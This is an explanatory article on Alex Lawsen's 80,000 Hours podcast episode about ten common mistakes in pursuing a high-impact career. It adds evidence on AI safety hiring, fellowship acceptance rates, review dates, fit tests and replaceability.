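# Alex Lawsen's ten common mistakes in pursuing a high-impact career

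## What are the ten mistakes, and where does the list come from?

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. Ben Todd and William MacAskill founded it in 2011, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *80,000 Hours*. It belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. Its name refers to roughly how many hours a person works in a career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years.

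On 6 September 2023, 80,000 Hours released *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make*, a 137-minute episode of its podcast 80k After Hours. Podcast host Luisa Rodriguez talked with Lawsen, who had managed the organisation's career advisers, about mistakes he kept seeing in people who wanted to do good with their work. Many of these people were drawn to AI safety, the effort to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm.

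Some of those errors concern 80,000 Hours' own rankings. It ranks world problems by how much good an extra person could do on each, and risks from AI have been at the top since 2016, according to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). In September 2025, it was also still ranking career paths roughly by expected impact while holding personal fit fixed. Personal fit is how well a particular person would do in a role, given their ability, interest and staying power. Holding it fixed meant comparing jobs as if one person would suit all of them equally.

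Arden, 80,000 Hours' website director, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that one person decides the order by judgement rather than by formula, starting from the previous order and surveying staff and outside advisers. By June 2026 the organisation had stopped presenting its main career list as a ranking. Its *Top career paths* marks six paths as key bottlenecks. Technical AI safety research, Lawsen's 2023 example of a number one path, is not among them, so anyone who chose it only because it ranked first no longer has that reason.

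80,000 Hours also offers free one-to-one video calls with an adviser. By early 2026, it had given individual advice to more than 7,500 people.

### The adviser

Lawsen was a teacher before he became a career adviser. He studied physics at Oxford, knew he wanted to teach, and started through Teach First, a British programme that gives graduates a few weeks of training and then places them in schools where many pupils have difficult home lives. In the 80,000 Hours transcript of the episode, he admits that he chose the programme mainly to show one of his parents that teaching wasn't a cop-out.

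He now thinks the programme also offered much better career capital than the ordinary route into teaching. Career capital is the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make a person more useful later. Here it included the interest of top consultancies, which recruit people who have finished the two-year programme. Lawsen doubts that he ever used it. Still, he had made a defensible choice for a reason he did not endorse, and much of the conversation is about people who reject defensible choices because they can see a selfish reason for them.

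Alex Lawsen taught mathematics and physics at a sixth-form college in London before he joined 80,000 Hours, according to his staff page at Coefficient Giving, his current employer. Rodriguez recorded the interview while he still managed the advisers at 80,000 Hours. By the time it came out, he had left for the AI governance team at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He is now a senior program officer there and works on the governance of AI companies in a team called Short Timelines Special Projects. "Short timelines" means that AI will match or exceed people at most work within a few years, and Coefficient Giving says the team takes on neglected projects that would matter most if that happens.

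Lawsen also sits on the board of 80,000 Hours, and his employer is its main funder, so this is an insider's list. It nonetheless starts with misuse of the organisation's rankings.

### The ten, in the episode's order

1. Taking 80,000 Hours' rankings too seriously: a reader sees technical AI safety research in first place and feels bound to do it, whatever their own talents.
2. Not trying hard enough to fail: a would-be writer drafts for two years, publishes almost nothing, and still has no idea whether the writing is any good.
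3. Feeling a need to have the most impact now: a student passes up learning that would let them do more good over a whole career.
4. Feeling a need to work directly on AI immediately: a person with short timelines takes whatever AI work is to hand, even where they are not ready for it or would do better at something else.
5. Declining a role because of replaceability, the idea that your impact in a job is only the difference between you and whoever would otherwise have done it: an applicant stays away because the next candidate would do nearly as well.
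6. Constantly considering other options: someone in a good job keeps looking for a better one, and either moves too often or never gives the present job full attention.
7. Overthinking the choice: a person waits to be sure which path is best and starts none of them.
8. Being unwilling to think things through: someone with doubts about the accepted priorities squashes them, assuming that cleverer people have settled the matter.
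9. Ignoring conventional career wisdom: a graduate gives no weight to a good mentor or a well-run employer.
10. Doing community work without being suited to it: a promising researcher runs a student group, dislikes it, and learns little that will be of use later.

The mistakes overlap enough that the list could probably be cut to seven. Rodriguez introduces the rush into AI as another version of the rush to have impact now, and Lawsen blames the same impatience for much of the community work done by people unsuited to it. For both restless comparison and endless deliberation, he recommends deciding with the information you have and then sticking with the decision for a set period.

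Rodriguez says she has made seven of the ten mistakes herself, though one underlying habit can count as three of them. She also worked for 80,000 Hours and had spent years among people who share its ideas, so her count suggests that people in that circle recognise the descriptions. It is much weaker evidence of how many other people they fit.

### Why "mistake" is an awkward word

The word "mistakes" was Rodriguez's. Lawsen kept it because he does want to correct these patterns of thought, but he had doubts about it. He rarely thinks the person on the call is at fault, and someone prone to guilt can easily take "you're making a mistake" to mean that they are a bad person. He suggested "adjustments to our advice" as an alternative. That phrase arguably describes the list better, because several items, such as taking the 80,000 Hours rankings too seriously, only make sense as corrections to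 something the listener has already absorbed.

If the items are adjustments, some listeners need the opposite adjustment, and Lawsen gives examples. Teachers, lawyers and doctors often consider only jobs within their profession, so they should probably explore more. A person who listens to no one and insists on reasoning everything out from first principles may be making a bigger mistake than one who defers. Lawsen also thinks a superb project manager who wonders whether to spend six months thinking about the core of the AI problem should just get on with organising. Rodriguez closes the episode by telling listeners who disagree with the advice that they may need to hear the reverse. 80,000 Hours has similarly said that readers with different personalities and starting views apply its articles in ways the staff did not anticipate.

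This leaves listeners to work out which sort of person they are, and the conversation doesn't help much with that. Someone who has never seriously looked at an alternative to their present job can hear the warning against constant comparison and feel excused from looking.

### What kind of evidence this is

Lawsen says the list began when he noticed some things that were unusually common in certain people of the sort his team advises, and that it grew as he noticed more. The team had plenty of material. According to 80,000 Hours' *Research process and principles*, its advisers speak to over a thousand people a year. But Lawsen gives no figure for the share of callers who show any of the ten patterns, and when Rodriguez asks what drives people to overthink their choices, he says he has no great sense of the relative frequency of the causes. He also doesn't compare people who followed the advice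 with similar people who did not, a comparison needed to find out whether following it leads to better careers.

The callers are also an unusual group. In January 2022 about half of those who applied got a call, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022). As of September 2026, the criteria in 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* favoured people who make social impact a main career goal, are somewhat familiar with the principles in the organisation's career guide, and could excel in a challenging career. They also favoured people interested in reducing risks from AI, and 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) describes the advising programme as strongly focused on AI.

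A filter like that would affect what an adviser sees. Only people who already know the guide can read too much into its rankings. People also tend to ask for careers advice when they are unsettled, so an adviser will meet many who are restlessly comparing options and very few who settled happily into a job five years ago. Some of the ten mistakes could be common on the calls and rare almost everywhere else.

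80,000 Hours publishes two results for its advising: 95% of the people it has advised would recommend the service to a friend, and 76% said they had changed their plans to something with higher impact. Both figures are self-reported, and the second doesn't show whether people carried out their new plans. Neither figure is about the ten mistakes in particular.

A little evidence suggests that the list is incomplete. In 80,000 Hours' *We've made mistakes in our careers*, staff members tell six stories about themselves and recommend the Lawsen episode to anyone who wants more. The first story is about not asking friends for help with job applications, which is not one of Lawsen's ten mistakes.

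The missing numbers matter more for some items than for others. Part of the case against rushing into AI work is arithmetic about probabilities, which a reader can check on paper. But how much harm comes from constantly looking at other jobs is an empirical question, and Lawsen relies on his impressions from the calls and his own experience to answer it.

### Two causes

Towards the end, Rodriguez asks for reflections, and Lawsen picks out two themes, one of which he calls going too far in a good direction. A person correctly moves away from mistaken conventional wisdom, but then goes too far. For instance, most people may well care too much about working for a big, impressive company, but Lawsen replies "I was with you until you said zero" to an imagined altruist who gives this no weight at all.

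Friends ought to catch this, and Lawsen offers an explanation for why they often don't. Suppose you think an event is 90% likely and I think it is 75% likely. If I say that I think it's less likely than you do and give my reasons, someone who missed the start of the conversation couldn't tell whether I mean 75% or 10%, because English has no short way of saying "I agree about the direction, but not as strongly as you".

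The same thing happens with careers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that most people give prestige a weight of 80 out of 100 when they choose a job, the sensible weight is 30, and you have gone down to zero. A friend at 30 tells you that prestige matters more than you think. The friend is right, but someone at 80 would say the same thing, and you have already rejected that person's view. Friends who have all read the same website also tend to repeat its advice to one another, which adds to the overcorrection.

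Lawsen also has a less flattering explanation. When a group has spotted an error in the wider world, its members can show their independence by trying harder than anyone else to avoid it. He suspects that some people who scorn status are still seeking it, but from a different audience. He thinks some things deserve a hard push, but that the right correction is not always a very large one.

The other theme is moral perfectionism, which means feeling obliged to do the very best thing and guilty about anything less. Rodriguez is the clearest example. Six or seven years into her working life, she had never held a job for more than twelve months. When someone suggested a role that sounded important, she felt ashamed if she did not seriously consider it, as though she were choosing a comfortable life over doing good. The same guilt keeps other people from starting anything, because no option seems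 certain enough to be the best. It can also make them distrust any job they would enjoy.

*Tim LeBon on how altruistic perfectionism is self-defeating* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) covers the problem at length, including how cognitive behavioural therapy can help. Lawsen recommends the interview to listeners who recognise the problem in themselves.

Lawsen's best guess is that moral perfectionism explains some of the cases, and not just his own and Rodriguez's. He is cautious about this because they both feel its pull strongly, and he knows he tends to assume other people's minds work like his.

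He also warned that he might not catch every theme. Another seems to be that many of the people in these stories have a low opinion of themselves. The reader who is unsuited to technical research concludes that they are no good at anything. The person who suppresses their doubts about the accepted priorities takes those doubts as proof that they are stupid. Rodriguez used to assume that any job she had could not be doing much good, because she was the one doing it.

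## How should someone choose a path, and when should they stop choosing?

### Why a ranking can't choose for one person

A list of the best careers on average isn't enough to choose a path, because people are good at different things and you also need to know who is best placed to do each job. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Lawsen contrasts this with an imaginary world in which ability is a single thing and the list would be enough. There, you could give the top job to the most able people until it was full, then the second job to the next most able, and so on.

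Differences in ability can easily reverse the order, as in this invented example. Suppose theoretical work on AI safety is worth 10 units a year when done superbly, and engineering work 7. A person who would reach 30% of that standard as a theorist and 90% as an engineer would produce 3 units a year in theory and 6.3 in engineering. Theory would have to be worth three times as much as engineering before this person should choose it. Lawsen expects such gaps in ability to be pretty big. He also thinks technical AI safety has plenty of people who are fairly good at maths and programming, but too few who are great at one specific thing.

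Lawsen's example is a programmer who writes good code so fast that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, doesn't speed them up. That talent draws them towards AI safety. Then someone tells them that real progress requires working out the whole problem from first principles, and they try to become a kind of philosopher. Lawsen thinks it's vanishingly unlikely that one person would be equally good at both jobs, though he doesn't say which matters more in general.

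The example is a little dated. In late 2025, MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Some described AI agents that build whole software features. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Senior engineers got far more out of these tools because they could tell when the generated code was badly designed. So a person's case for choosing engineering now rests more on good judgement about code, and less on speed at writing it, than it did in 2023.

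Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, warned about the rankings years before Lawsen did. In *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020), he describes them as a way to brainstorm options, which readers should then check against their own circumstances and fit. Apparently many readers remembered the order without the caveat. Lawsen accepts this as a disadvantage of ranked lists.

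### "Technical or nothing"

Some people correctly rule themselves out of technical research and then stop looking for another path. Lawsen suspects this happens because society treats mathematical or scientific ability as a sign of general intelligence more than it does the other abilities that make people great at their jobs.

The belief looks even worse in 2026. In an interview recorded that May and summarised by Qureshi (2026), Todd says many organisations name operations as their biggest shortage, which includes management, accounting, recruitment and even finding an office. He adds communications and policy to the list, and thinks people can get into these roles in a couple of months without a background in AI.

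In the most direct survey, from September 2025, Todd and his colleague Conor Barnes asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations about their hiring needs (80,000 Hours, *Survey results*, 2025). The leaders found it hardest to hire great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. The write-up doesn't give the number of leaders who named each group, so we can't tell which is hardest to find.

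Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, counted the skills attached to AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was the most common, at 43% of postings, followed by policy at 24%. Operations accounted for between 15% and 19%, depending on how you treat an old label that also covered strategy. Among 349 leadership jobs, only 8.6% called for research skills, while just over half called for management. These figures measure how often employers advertise for a skill, and a commonly advertised job can still be easy to fill.

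Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argues that people with a good knowledge of AI safety underrate grantmaking, the work of finding and assessing projects for a funder to support. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports Hazell's estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this for AI safety. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he says they often leave promising opportunities unfunded. Hazell has since joined another funder, so he is recommending his own line of work, but he was also well placed to see what went unfunded. It's less clear whether a beginner could do the job. 80,000 Hours says that becoming a grantmaker often involves getting to know a field first, whereas Hazell became one after graduate school.

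Non-research jobs are still hard to get. Zurek has heard that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering AI safety as the most complicated career move they had made. That seems inconsistent with Todd's figure of a couple of months, except perhaps for someone whose skills an employer already wants. In research, the technical organisations that MATS interviewed mostly lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. In both kinds of work, the shortage seems to be mainly of experienced people.

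The "technical or nothing" view is wrong, but someone who gives up research for operations because operations is the new bottleneck repeats Lawsen's first mistake by following a newer list.

### How far to trust other people's conclusions

Rankings of problems are tempting partly because it's hard to work out which problems matter most, and someone else has already tried. Lawsen doesn't much mind if people accept a ranking, as long as they aren't suppressing their own doubts.

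Lawsen's middle position is that people who notice a tension between their own view and the accepted one should spend some time on it. They should aim to learn enough to say that something in this direction seems worth a serious effort, even if the details stay unclear. They don't need to solve moral philosophy before taking a job. His reason is largely practical, since someone who overrides their own intuitions to take a job probably won't do it very well.

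He doesn't say which doubts deserve the most weight, but it probably depends on what the doubt is about. You know more than any website about what you enjoy and what you're good at, so doubts about those should count for a lot. A specialist probably knows more than you do about how likely an engineered pandemic is, so a doubt about that is mainly a reason to read the specialist's argument and see whether it resolves the doubt.

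It also helps to know who the advice is for, and 80,000 Hours hasn't always made that clear. Several years before the Lawsen episode, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that 80,000 Hours almost never specified the intended audience of its pages, and that the site left many of the critic's friends demoralised and hopeless. Another reader thought the site's standards implied that even someone who earned $200,000 and gave away $60,000 was a failure.

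80,000 Hours replied that it deeply regretted this effect, that it also often heard the opposite reaction, and that its staff would consider such a donor a significant success. It attributed much of the problem to its decision to concentrate on filling a small number of key roles, while many people still sent newcomers to the site for general careers advice. It promised to be clearer about its intended audience. Neither side knew how many readers had come away discouraged. Still, the explanation fits what Lawsen later saw on his calls, because most people will see a list meant to fill a few very demanding jobs as a list of things they can't do.

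### Five friends and one podcast

Advice can seem better supported than it is when several people repeat it from the same source. Suppose five friends tell you that you care too much about prestige, and all five got the idea from the same podcast. Lawsen thinks it's easy to treat this as five independent pieces of evidence. If someone asked how independent the opinions were, you would say they were closely linked, but normally nobody asks.

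The difference can be large. Suppose you think the advice is equally likely to be right or wrong for you, and a friend is twice as likely to give it if it's right than if it's wrong. Five friends who each worked it out separately would move the odds from 1:1 to 32:1, or about 97%. If all five are repeating one podcast, and the podcast is only as reliable as one friend, the odds move only to 2:1, or 67%. Real friends fall in between, because one who has watched you at work, or who followed the advice and regretted it, knows something the podcast couldn't tell you. So it's worth asking people where they got their opinion before you count how many share it.

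The sources on operations jobs also overlap, so they provide more evidence than a single source would, but less than their number suggests. Todd helped run the 2025 survey and may well have had it in mind in the 2026 interview. Zurek's job counts come from adverts that 80,000 Hours selected and labelled, and Zurek warns that *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* relies heavily on a few people and organisations that publish a lot.

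### Choose, work, then look again

Lawsen offers the same procedure to people who can't stop comparing jobs and to people who can't bring themselves to start one:

1. Before you begin researching, decide how much research is reasonable.
2. Do that much, consider the options seriously, and choose the one that looks best on what you know.
3. Work at it until a review date, a date fixed in advance before which you don't, by default, reconsider your choice.
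4. When the date comes, gather more information and choose again.

People who keep switching paths never get very good at anything. But Lawsen also often sees people who stay in a job that seems to him objectively great, yet whose doubts make them feel terrible about it and spend their energy applying for other jobs.

A review date gives people an answer when someone suggests a new opportunity. Lawsen would say that he next looks at options in a couple of years, and that it would take a lot to make him consider this one sooner. He treats the date as a strong default that a very good case could override. Some people who feel guilty about every option they haven't explored may do better with a firm commitment.

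Lawsen compares the choice to rowing alone. Rowers face backwards, so one who wanted to watch the route constantly would have to turn round and push the oars while holding a map and compass. They would stay exactly on course but hardly move. A rower who points the boat roughly the right way, rows hard for a minute, stops to check, and rows again would drift a little but go much faster. In a career, someone who concentrates on a job also learns more about how well they do it.

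How long to pursue an option before reconsidering it depends on how much you already know. For a beginner, Lawsen suggests a day of thinking and then a week of finding out more about one option. If that goes well, they might give it another three weeks, and if not, they could try something else for a week. For people at about the same career stage as him and Rodriguez, he has a couple of years in mind. In the 2020 interview, Todd similarly advised reviewing your career about once a year or at a major decision point, more often if you're new or unsure and less often if you're confident.

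The same proportions apply to people who overthink. Lawsen says that pure information gathering should very rarely take even 20% as long as the work itself, and should probably take much less. For a two-year job, 20% would be nearly five months. Rodriguez asks whether she took too long when she spent about a month deciding on a 12-month role, roughly 8%, and he says it wasn't insane. He thinks it is worse to spend six months wondering whether there are any jobs to apply for and then apply for three.

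Lawsen has no data behind the 20%. He favors keeping research short because reading about a job soon stops teaching you much, and sometimes you have to do the work to find out whether you like it. Todd mentions an academic who thought a lot about spending a year's sabbatical elsewhere but hadn't considered visiting for a week.

Lawsen blames moral perfectionism, friends who ask whether you're really doing the best thing, and the difficulty of the decision itself. For most decisions it's sensible to wait until you're reasonably sure. But someone choosing how to reduce a catastrophic risk faces moral and factual uncertainty and gets very little useful feedback, so they may never be reasonably sure, however much they read.

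### The case for leaving sooner

80,000 Hours has also published contrary advice, though it says the views aren't its own. One person quoted in its *Anonymous contributors answer* thinks that people should be "way more willing to jump ship". This contributor would stay in a job for perhaps six months, to avoid wasting the employer's training, but would start asking on arrival whether something else was a better fit. The contributor argues that spending a year or two in the wrong job is no tragedy, but spending 20 or 30 years in it is.

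Another contributor to the same collection in effect disagrees, and thinks that reaching world-class level might take 30 to 80 good hours a week, for 45 to 50 weeks a year, over at least five years. Even the low end comes to 6,750 hours. At that rate, someone who leaves after nine months has put in about 1,000 hours, and not all of what they learned will carry over to the next job.

A review date settles part of this. Someone new to a field could set theirs at six months, which would meet the first contributor's minimum and still give them time to work without distraction. But the date doesn't settle whether to start comparing on the first day, which is the habit Lawsen wants people to drop.

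Some experimental evidence supports leaving. In *Heads or Tails* (2016), the economist Steven Levitt describes a website he opened in January 2013 for people struggling with a decision. They picked a question, such as whether to quit their job, answered a short survey, and tossed a virtual coin. If it came up for change, the site encouraged them to make the change within two months; otherwise, it told them to leave things as they were for at least that long. Levitt surveyed them again two and six months later. In about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them about quitting a job.

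On important questions, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, about 56% of those who answered the two-month survey had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. A toss for change therefore made a change about 12 percentage points more likely than a toss against it. After six months, people whose toss favored an important change were happier on average than those whose toss favored staying as they were. Because the tosses were random, the result can't simply mean that happier people are more willing to make changes. Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices.

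Levitt's result may not fully apply to Lawsen's callers. He recruited through his own Freakonomics podcast and blog, Reddit, the blog Marginal Revolution, and articles in the *Financial Times* and *Forbes*, and he calls the participants "far from representative". Completed surveys fell from 13,935 at two months to 8,159 at six. He measured how happy people said they were, not how much good they did. He also studied single changes, so the result is weak evidence about someone like Rodriguez, who had been changing jobs every year.

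One result of the experiment still counts somewhat against setting a review date. The people assigned by the coin to wait had, in effect, a review date two months off, and on important questions they ended up less happy on average. But they were already torn when they arrived, whereas someone with a review date should be torn only when the review comes round. The two pieces of advice are compatible if you stay put between reviews and lean towards going when you are evenly split at a review.

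Lawsen makes an exception when someone presents a very strong case for another job, but he doesn't make one for a person who discovers in the second month of a two-year plan that they can't stand the work. Anyone who adopts his policy should probably add that exception, and decide before they start how bad the work would have to be to bring the date forward.

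## How can someone find out whether a kind of work suits them, and should they apply?

### A test needs a way to fail

A review date helps only if you learned something in the months before it. Lawsen often meets people who have "tried" a career in such a way that no result could have put them off. He calls this not trying hard enough to fail. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says you should be able to describe a situation in which you would conclude that the thing isn't working. A fit test, in this sense, is a short, planned trial that could show that a kind of work doesn't suit you.

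Rodriguez offers herself as an example. She did a work trial for a research job at 80,000 Hours under Robert Wiblin, who interviews guests for its main podcast, and didn't get the job. Wiblin told her to find another research job and try hard to excel at it, because falling short would be valuable information. She found one at Rethink Priorities, but she hid her early drafts in case they were bad and put off publishing to avoid criticism. The job went pretty well. Lawsen's explanation is that a capable person who works very hard and shows nobody their early drafts will reliably produce something that is at least fine. She had therefore more or less guaranteed a result that couldn't give her a reason to try something else, such as podcasting.

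He used to do something similar with exams. He prepared less than his classmates, so a good mark always left open the possibility that he would have done astonishingly well with more effort. He now thinks you should want to rule that possibility out, so you can look at something else. His standard for a career you might spend years on is doing the work really well and enjoying it. People who never feel they are doing well should rely more on what colleagues and managers tell them.

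### A weekend instead of six months

Lawsen sees this most clearly in upskilling, which means studying to prepare for a new field before holding a job in it. He thinks a couple of hours of reading a week is fine at the start, when you are only deciding whether you want to read more. But after six months of this without a plan, someone will be no closer to knowing whether to switch careers.

Someone who tries out a kind of work for an hour and a half a week can't tell good progress from bad, because nobody knows how much a person should learn in that time. The number of hours isn't really the problem, since six months at that rate adds up to 39 hours, or nearly four ten-hour weekends.

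Lawsen would rather people tested their fit for a kind of work by spending an intensive weekend on it. His example comes from a forum post about testing your fit for biosecurity, the work of preventing dangerous outbreaks. You spend five hours each day writing a summary of some part of the field, which needn't include original research. Then you send it to a few people and see whether they think it's nonsense. Even before they reply, you know what the work was like and how you'd feel about doing it for a week.

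A test like this can easily give a false negative, suggesting that the work doesn't suit someone when it does. Rodriguez gives the example of someone who tries independent research, struggles to stay on task alone, and gives up on research, even though the job they wanted would have come with a manager. Lawsen adds the person who has never done a timed exercise longer than an hour and takes their tiredness after 90 minutes as a sign that the work doesn't suit them. He would finish the weekend and then judge it as a whole. You could also ask whether you'd enjoy a weekend sprint on any kind of work.

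The conversation gives less attention to the opposite error, which is deciding too early that a kind of work is a good fit. Almost any new subject can be fun for ten hours, so enjoying a weekend of it is a reason to run a longer test but poor evidence that the interest will last.

Lawsen admits that all this is frightening. If you avoid real tests because you have nothing to fall back on, he suggests arranging a fallback first. When Rodriguez tried out as a podcast host, she knew she could probably edit episodes or help Wiblin prepare interviews if it went badly. She also told her partner beforehand that she might fail.

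### What rejections tell you

Applying for jobs is another way to test fit, but people often misread the result. Lawsen describes callers who say they have good evidence that they'll never make it in a field. When he asks for details, he learns that they applied for four extremely competitive jobs and reached the final round for two and the round before it for the others. He thinks such a person hasn't applied to enough things. Huon Porteous, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made this mistake as a student. In an 80,000 Hours piece on staff members' mistakes, he says he gave up on quantitative finance after applying for two internships. One firm rejected him after seven interviews, which he took as especially damning because it had seen so much of him, and he ignored how much he'd enjoyed the maths problems.

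Lawsen suggests that job seekers check whether their applications form a pyramid. A decent share, but fewer than half, should pass the first stage, and fewer than half of those should pass the second. Someone who passes the first stage nearly every time is probably aiming too low.

An invented example shows why the stage matters. Suppose a job has four stages, you have a 40% chance of passing each, and the outcomes are independent. Each application then has a 2.6% chance of success (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and 20 applications produce no offer about 60% of the time. Five applications in a row would fail at the first stage about 8% of the time. If that happens, Lawsen advises having someone check your CV for silly errors and then applying a lot more.

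A weaker candidate with a 20% chance at each stage would get no offer from 20 applications about 97% of the time. That is only 1.6 times as likely as it is for you, so having no offer barely distinguishes the two of you. Passing the first stage in eight of the 20 is stronger evidence, because it is about eight times as likely for you as for the weaker candidate. So it's worth writing down how far each application got.

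Real applications aren't independent, because whatever put off one employer may put off the next. Dan MacKinlay makes this point in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, and some figures from SPAR, an online programme that pairs people with research mentors, fit it. In autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two SPAR projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. If two applications gave a 13% chance and each were independent, eight would give about 43%. Applying more still seems to help, though keener and better-prepared people may also send more applications. With correlated results, the chance of 20 failures in a row is higher than the 60% above.

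If you've applied for 20 jobs you had a decent shot at and none of the applications got far, Lawsen would consider it reasonable to stop trying to enter that field for now. He doesn't treat 20 as a fixed number, since it's far too few in some fields and ten would be enough in others.

### Current odds in AI safety

MATS had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made offers to 126 of them, or 5.7%. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that the funnel was less regular than Lawsen's pyramid. A language model did the first screen and let through 90% of applicants, so passing it meant very little. The next stage, also scored by a language model, let through only 40% of those who remained. Mentors then invited about 65% of those left to a further test or interview, and ranked 36% of the people they invited. Passing a stage is hard to interpret without knowing what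 that stage filters for.

The odds used to be much better. According to a MATS comment in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the programme took 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, puts its own rate at about 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*

A low acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher standard, because the rate also depends on who applies. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts programmes into levels, admittedly by feel, and puts Pivotal a level below MATS, even though Pivotal accepts a smaller share of applicants.

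Selection is also very noisy. MATS (2026) found that, across three cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in the ratings mentors later gave. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how well they then did. Mentors could rate only people who had been good enough to get in, which weakens any such link, but it is still hard to treat one rejection as a reliable measure of someone's ability.

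About a quarter of the applicants for the summer 2026 MATS cohort had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Some had presumably improved, but people who came close the first time are also more likely to reapply.

### Would someone else do the job just as well?

Some people don't apply for a job because they think they're replaceable. This reasoning makes most sense for medical school, where the number of places is fixed. If you don't apply, someone slightly worse at entrance exams becomes a doctor instead. The difference between the two of you is probably worth much less than an extra doctor.

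Lawsen has two replies for the kind of job his callers want. One is that the best candidate may be far better than the second-best. Many of these jobs need several skills at once, and the effects of those skills can multiply. In a hypothetical case, someone 20% better than a rival at each of four skills would be about twice as productive, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Employers also choose people for these jobs using demanding tests just before the work starts, rather than exams taken at 18.

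Wiblin explored this reply in 2019 with a spreadsheet, which he describes in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* He drew imaginary applicants at random from a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes height, and measured the gap between the best two in larger and larger pools. The gap shrank quickly and levelled off at around 0.3 standard deviations. If ability has a thin-tailed distribution like this one, an employer that loses its first choice faces only a modest setback.

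Next he turned each score into an exponent, which gives a log-normal distribution. Most people's output is then low and a few people's is enormous, as with income or academic citations. This time the gap grew as more people applied. A bigger pool contains more people who might come close to the best, but it is also more likely to contain someone with exceptionally high output, and the second effect was stronger.

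The table illustrates the method with new figures, not Wiblin's. In the heavy-tailed columns, the median applicant produces 1 unit, and an applicant one standard deviation better produces 2.7.

| Applicants | Thin tail: lead of the best over the second | Heavy tail: output of the best | Heavy tail: output of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 standard deviations | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.36 standard deviations | 12.3 | 8.6 |
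| 1,000 | 0.29 standard deviations | 25.6 | 19.2 |

When output is heavy-tailed, the best candidate's lead over the second grows from about 2 units to more than 6 as the field gets more crowded. But the second candidate's output also rises from under 60% of the best candidate's to 75%. So whether a crowded field makes you more or less replaceable depends partly on whether you measure the gap in units or percentages, and for impact you should usually use units.

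The result also depends on how much people's output varies. Wiblin found that if he reduced the spread so that someone one standard deviation better produced only about 1.5 times as much, the lead stayed the same however many people applied. When an employer hires ten people at once, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. When he added errors in the employer's judgement, all the gaps shrank.

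Wiblin was very unsure which distribution real jobs follow. He had seen evidence that output is normally distributed even among doctors, but suspected heavier tails in research. He also noted that very weak candidates don't apply and very strong ones look for something more senior, which would narrow the gaps between applicants. The model shows that a job can attract many applicants and still have a top candidate who is hard to replace, but you can't use it to work out whether the job you're considering is like that.

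### The case that the gaps are overstated

Siobhan Ball had applied for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism in just over six months when she wrote *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025). Each job had attracted hundreds of candidates, and one had attracted more than 1,200. She thinks most of these jobs are ordinary marketing, fundraising or programme work that many applicants could do competently, and doubts that finding the very best person justifies months of tests.

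Several people who hire replied. One argued that open rounds are fairer than recruiting through contacts, because networks favour people like those already in them. Someone at 80,000 Hours had run five hiring rounds with around 100 applicants each, and feared that telling unsure applicants to stay away would put off some of the best. A commenter from Animal Advocacy Careers said that employers had to readvertise 18% of the high-impact jobs it listed between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of its other listings. This is some evidence of real shortages, but part of the difference arises because some jobs were put in the high-impact group for needing scarce skills.

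The most direct evidence was a 2024 survey in which leaders in the movement put the gap in value between their first and second choices at a median of $50,000 for junior hires and $225,000 for senior ones. Ball gave this little weight because only seven people had answered. Another commenter calculated that the gap was about a third of the value of the job, so an employer should be as happy with the first choice working roughly two-thirds of the hours as with the second choice working full time. The commenter thought this was too much, and pointed out that leaders had watched their first choice do the job but could only imagine how the runner-up would have done. If running the same hiring round five times would produce three or four different winners, the winner of any one round is unlikely to be far ahead.

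I'd say Ball has the better of this for a typical communications job, and the employers for unusual senior ones.

 The MATS figures on noise also suggest that employers everywhere should be less sure who their best candidate is.

### Where the other candidate goes

Lawsen's other reply applies whatever the size of the gap. If the runner-up also cares about the problem and is good at this kind of work, your taking the job frees them to do something else, which will probably be valuable too. They may displace someone in turn, and so on. Nobody can trace all these effects, so he suggests applying for the jobs in which you think you'd do the most good, and choosing the best of those you're offered.

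This reply is weaker when good applicants far outnumber jobs. Ball knows someone who spent eight years at a leading organisation in the movement and was struggling to find her next post there. If the runner-up finds nothing comparable, freeing them does less good. But this is hardly a reason not to apply. Rodriguez points out that applicants know little about their competitors and often underrate themselves, whereas the hiring manager can see the whole pool.

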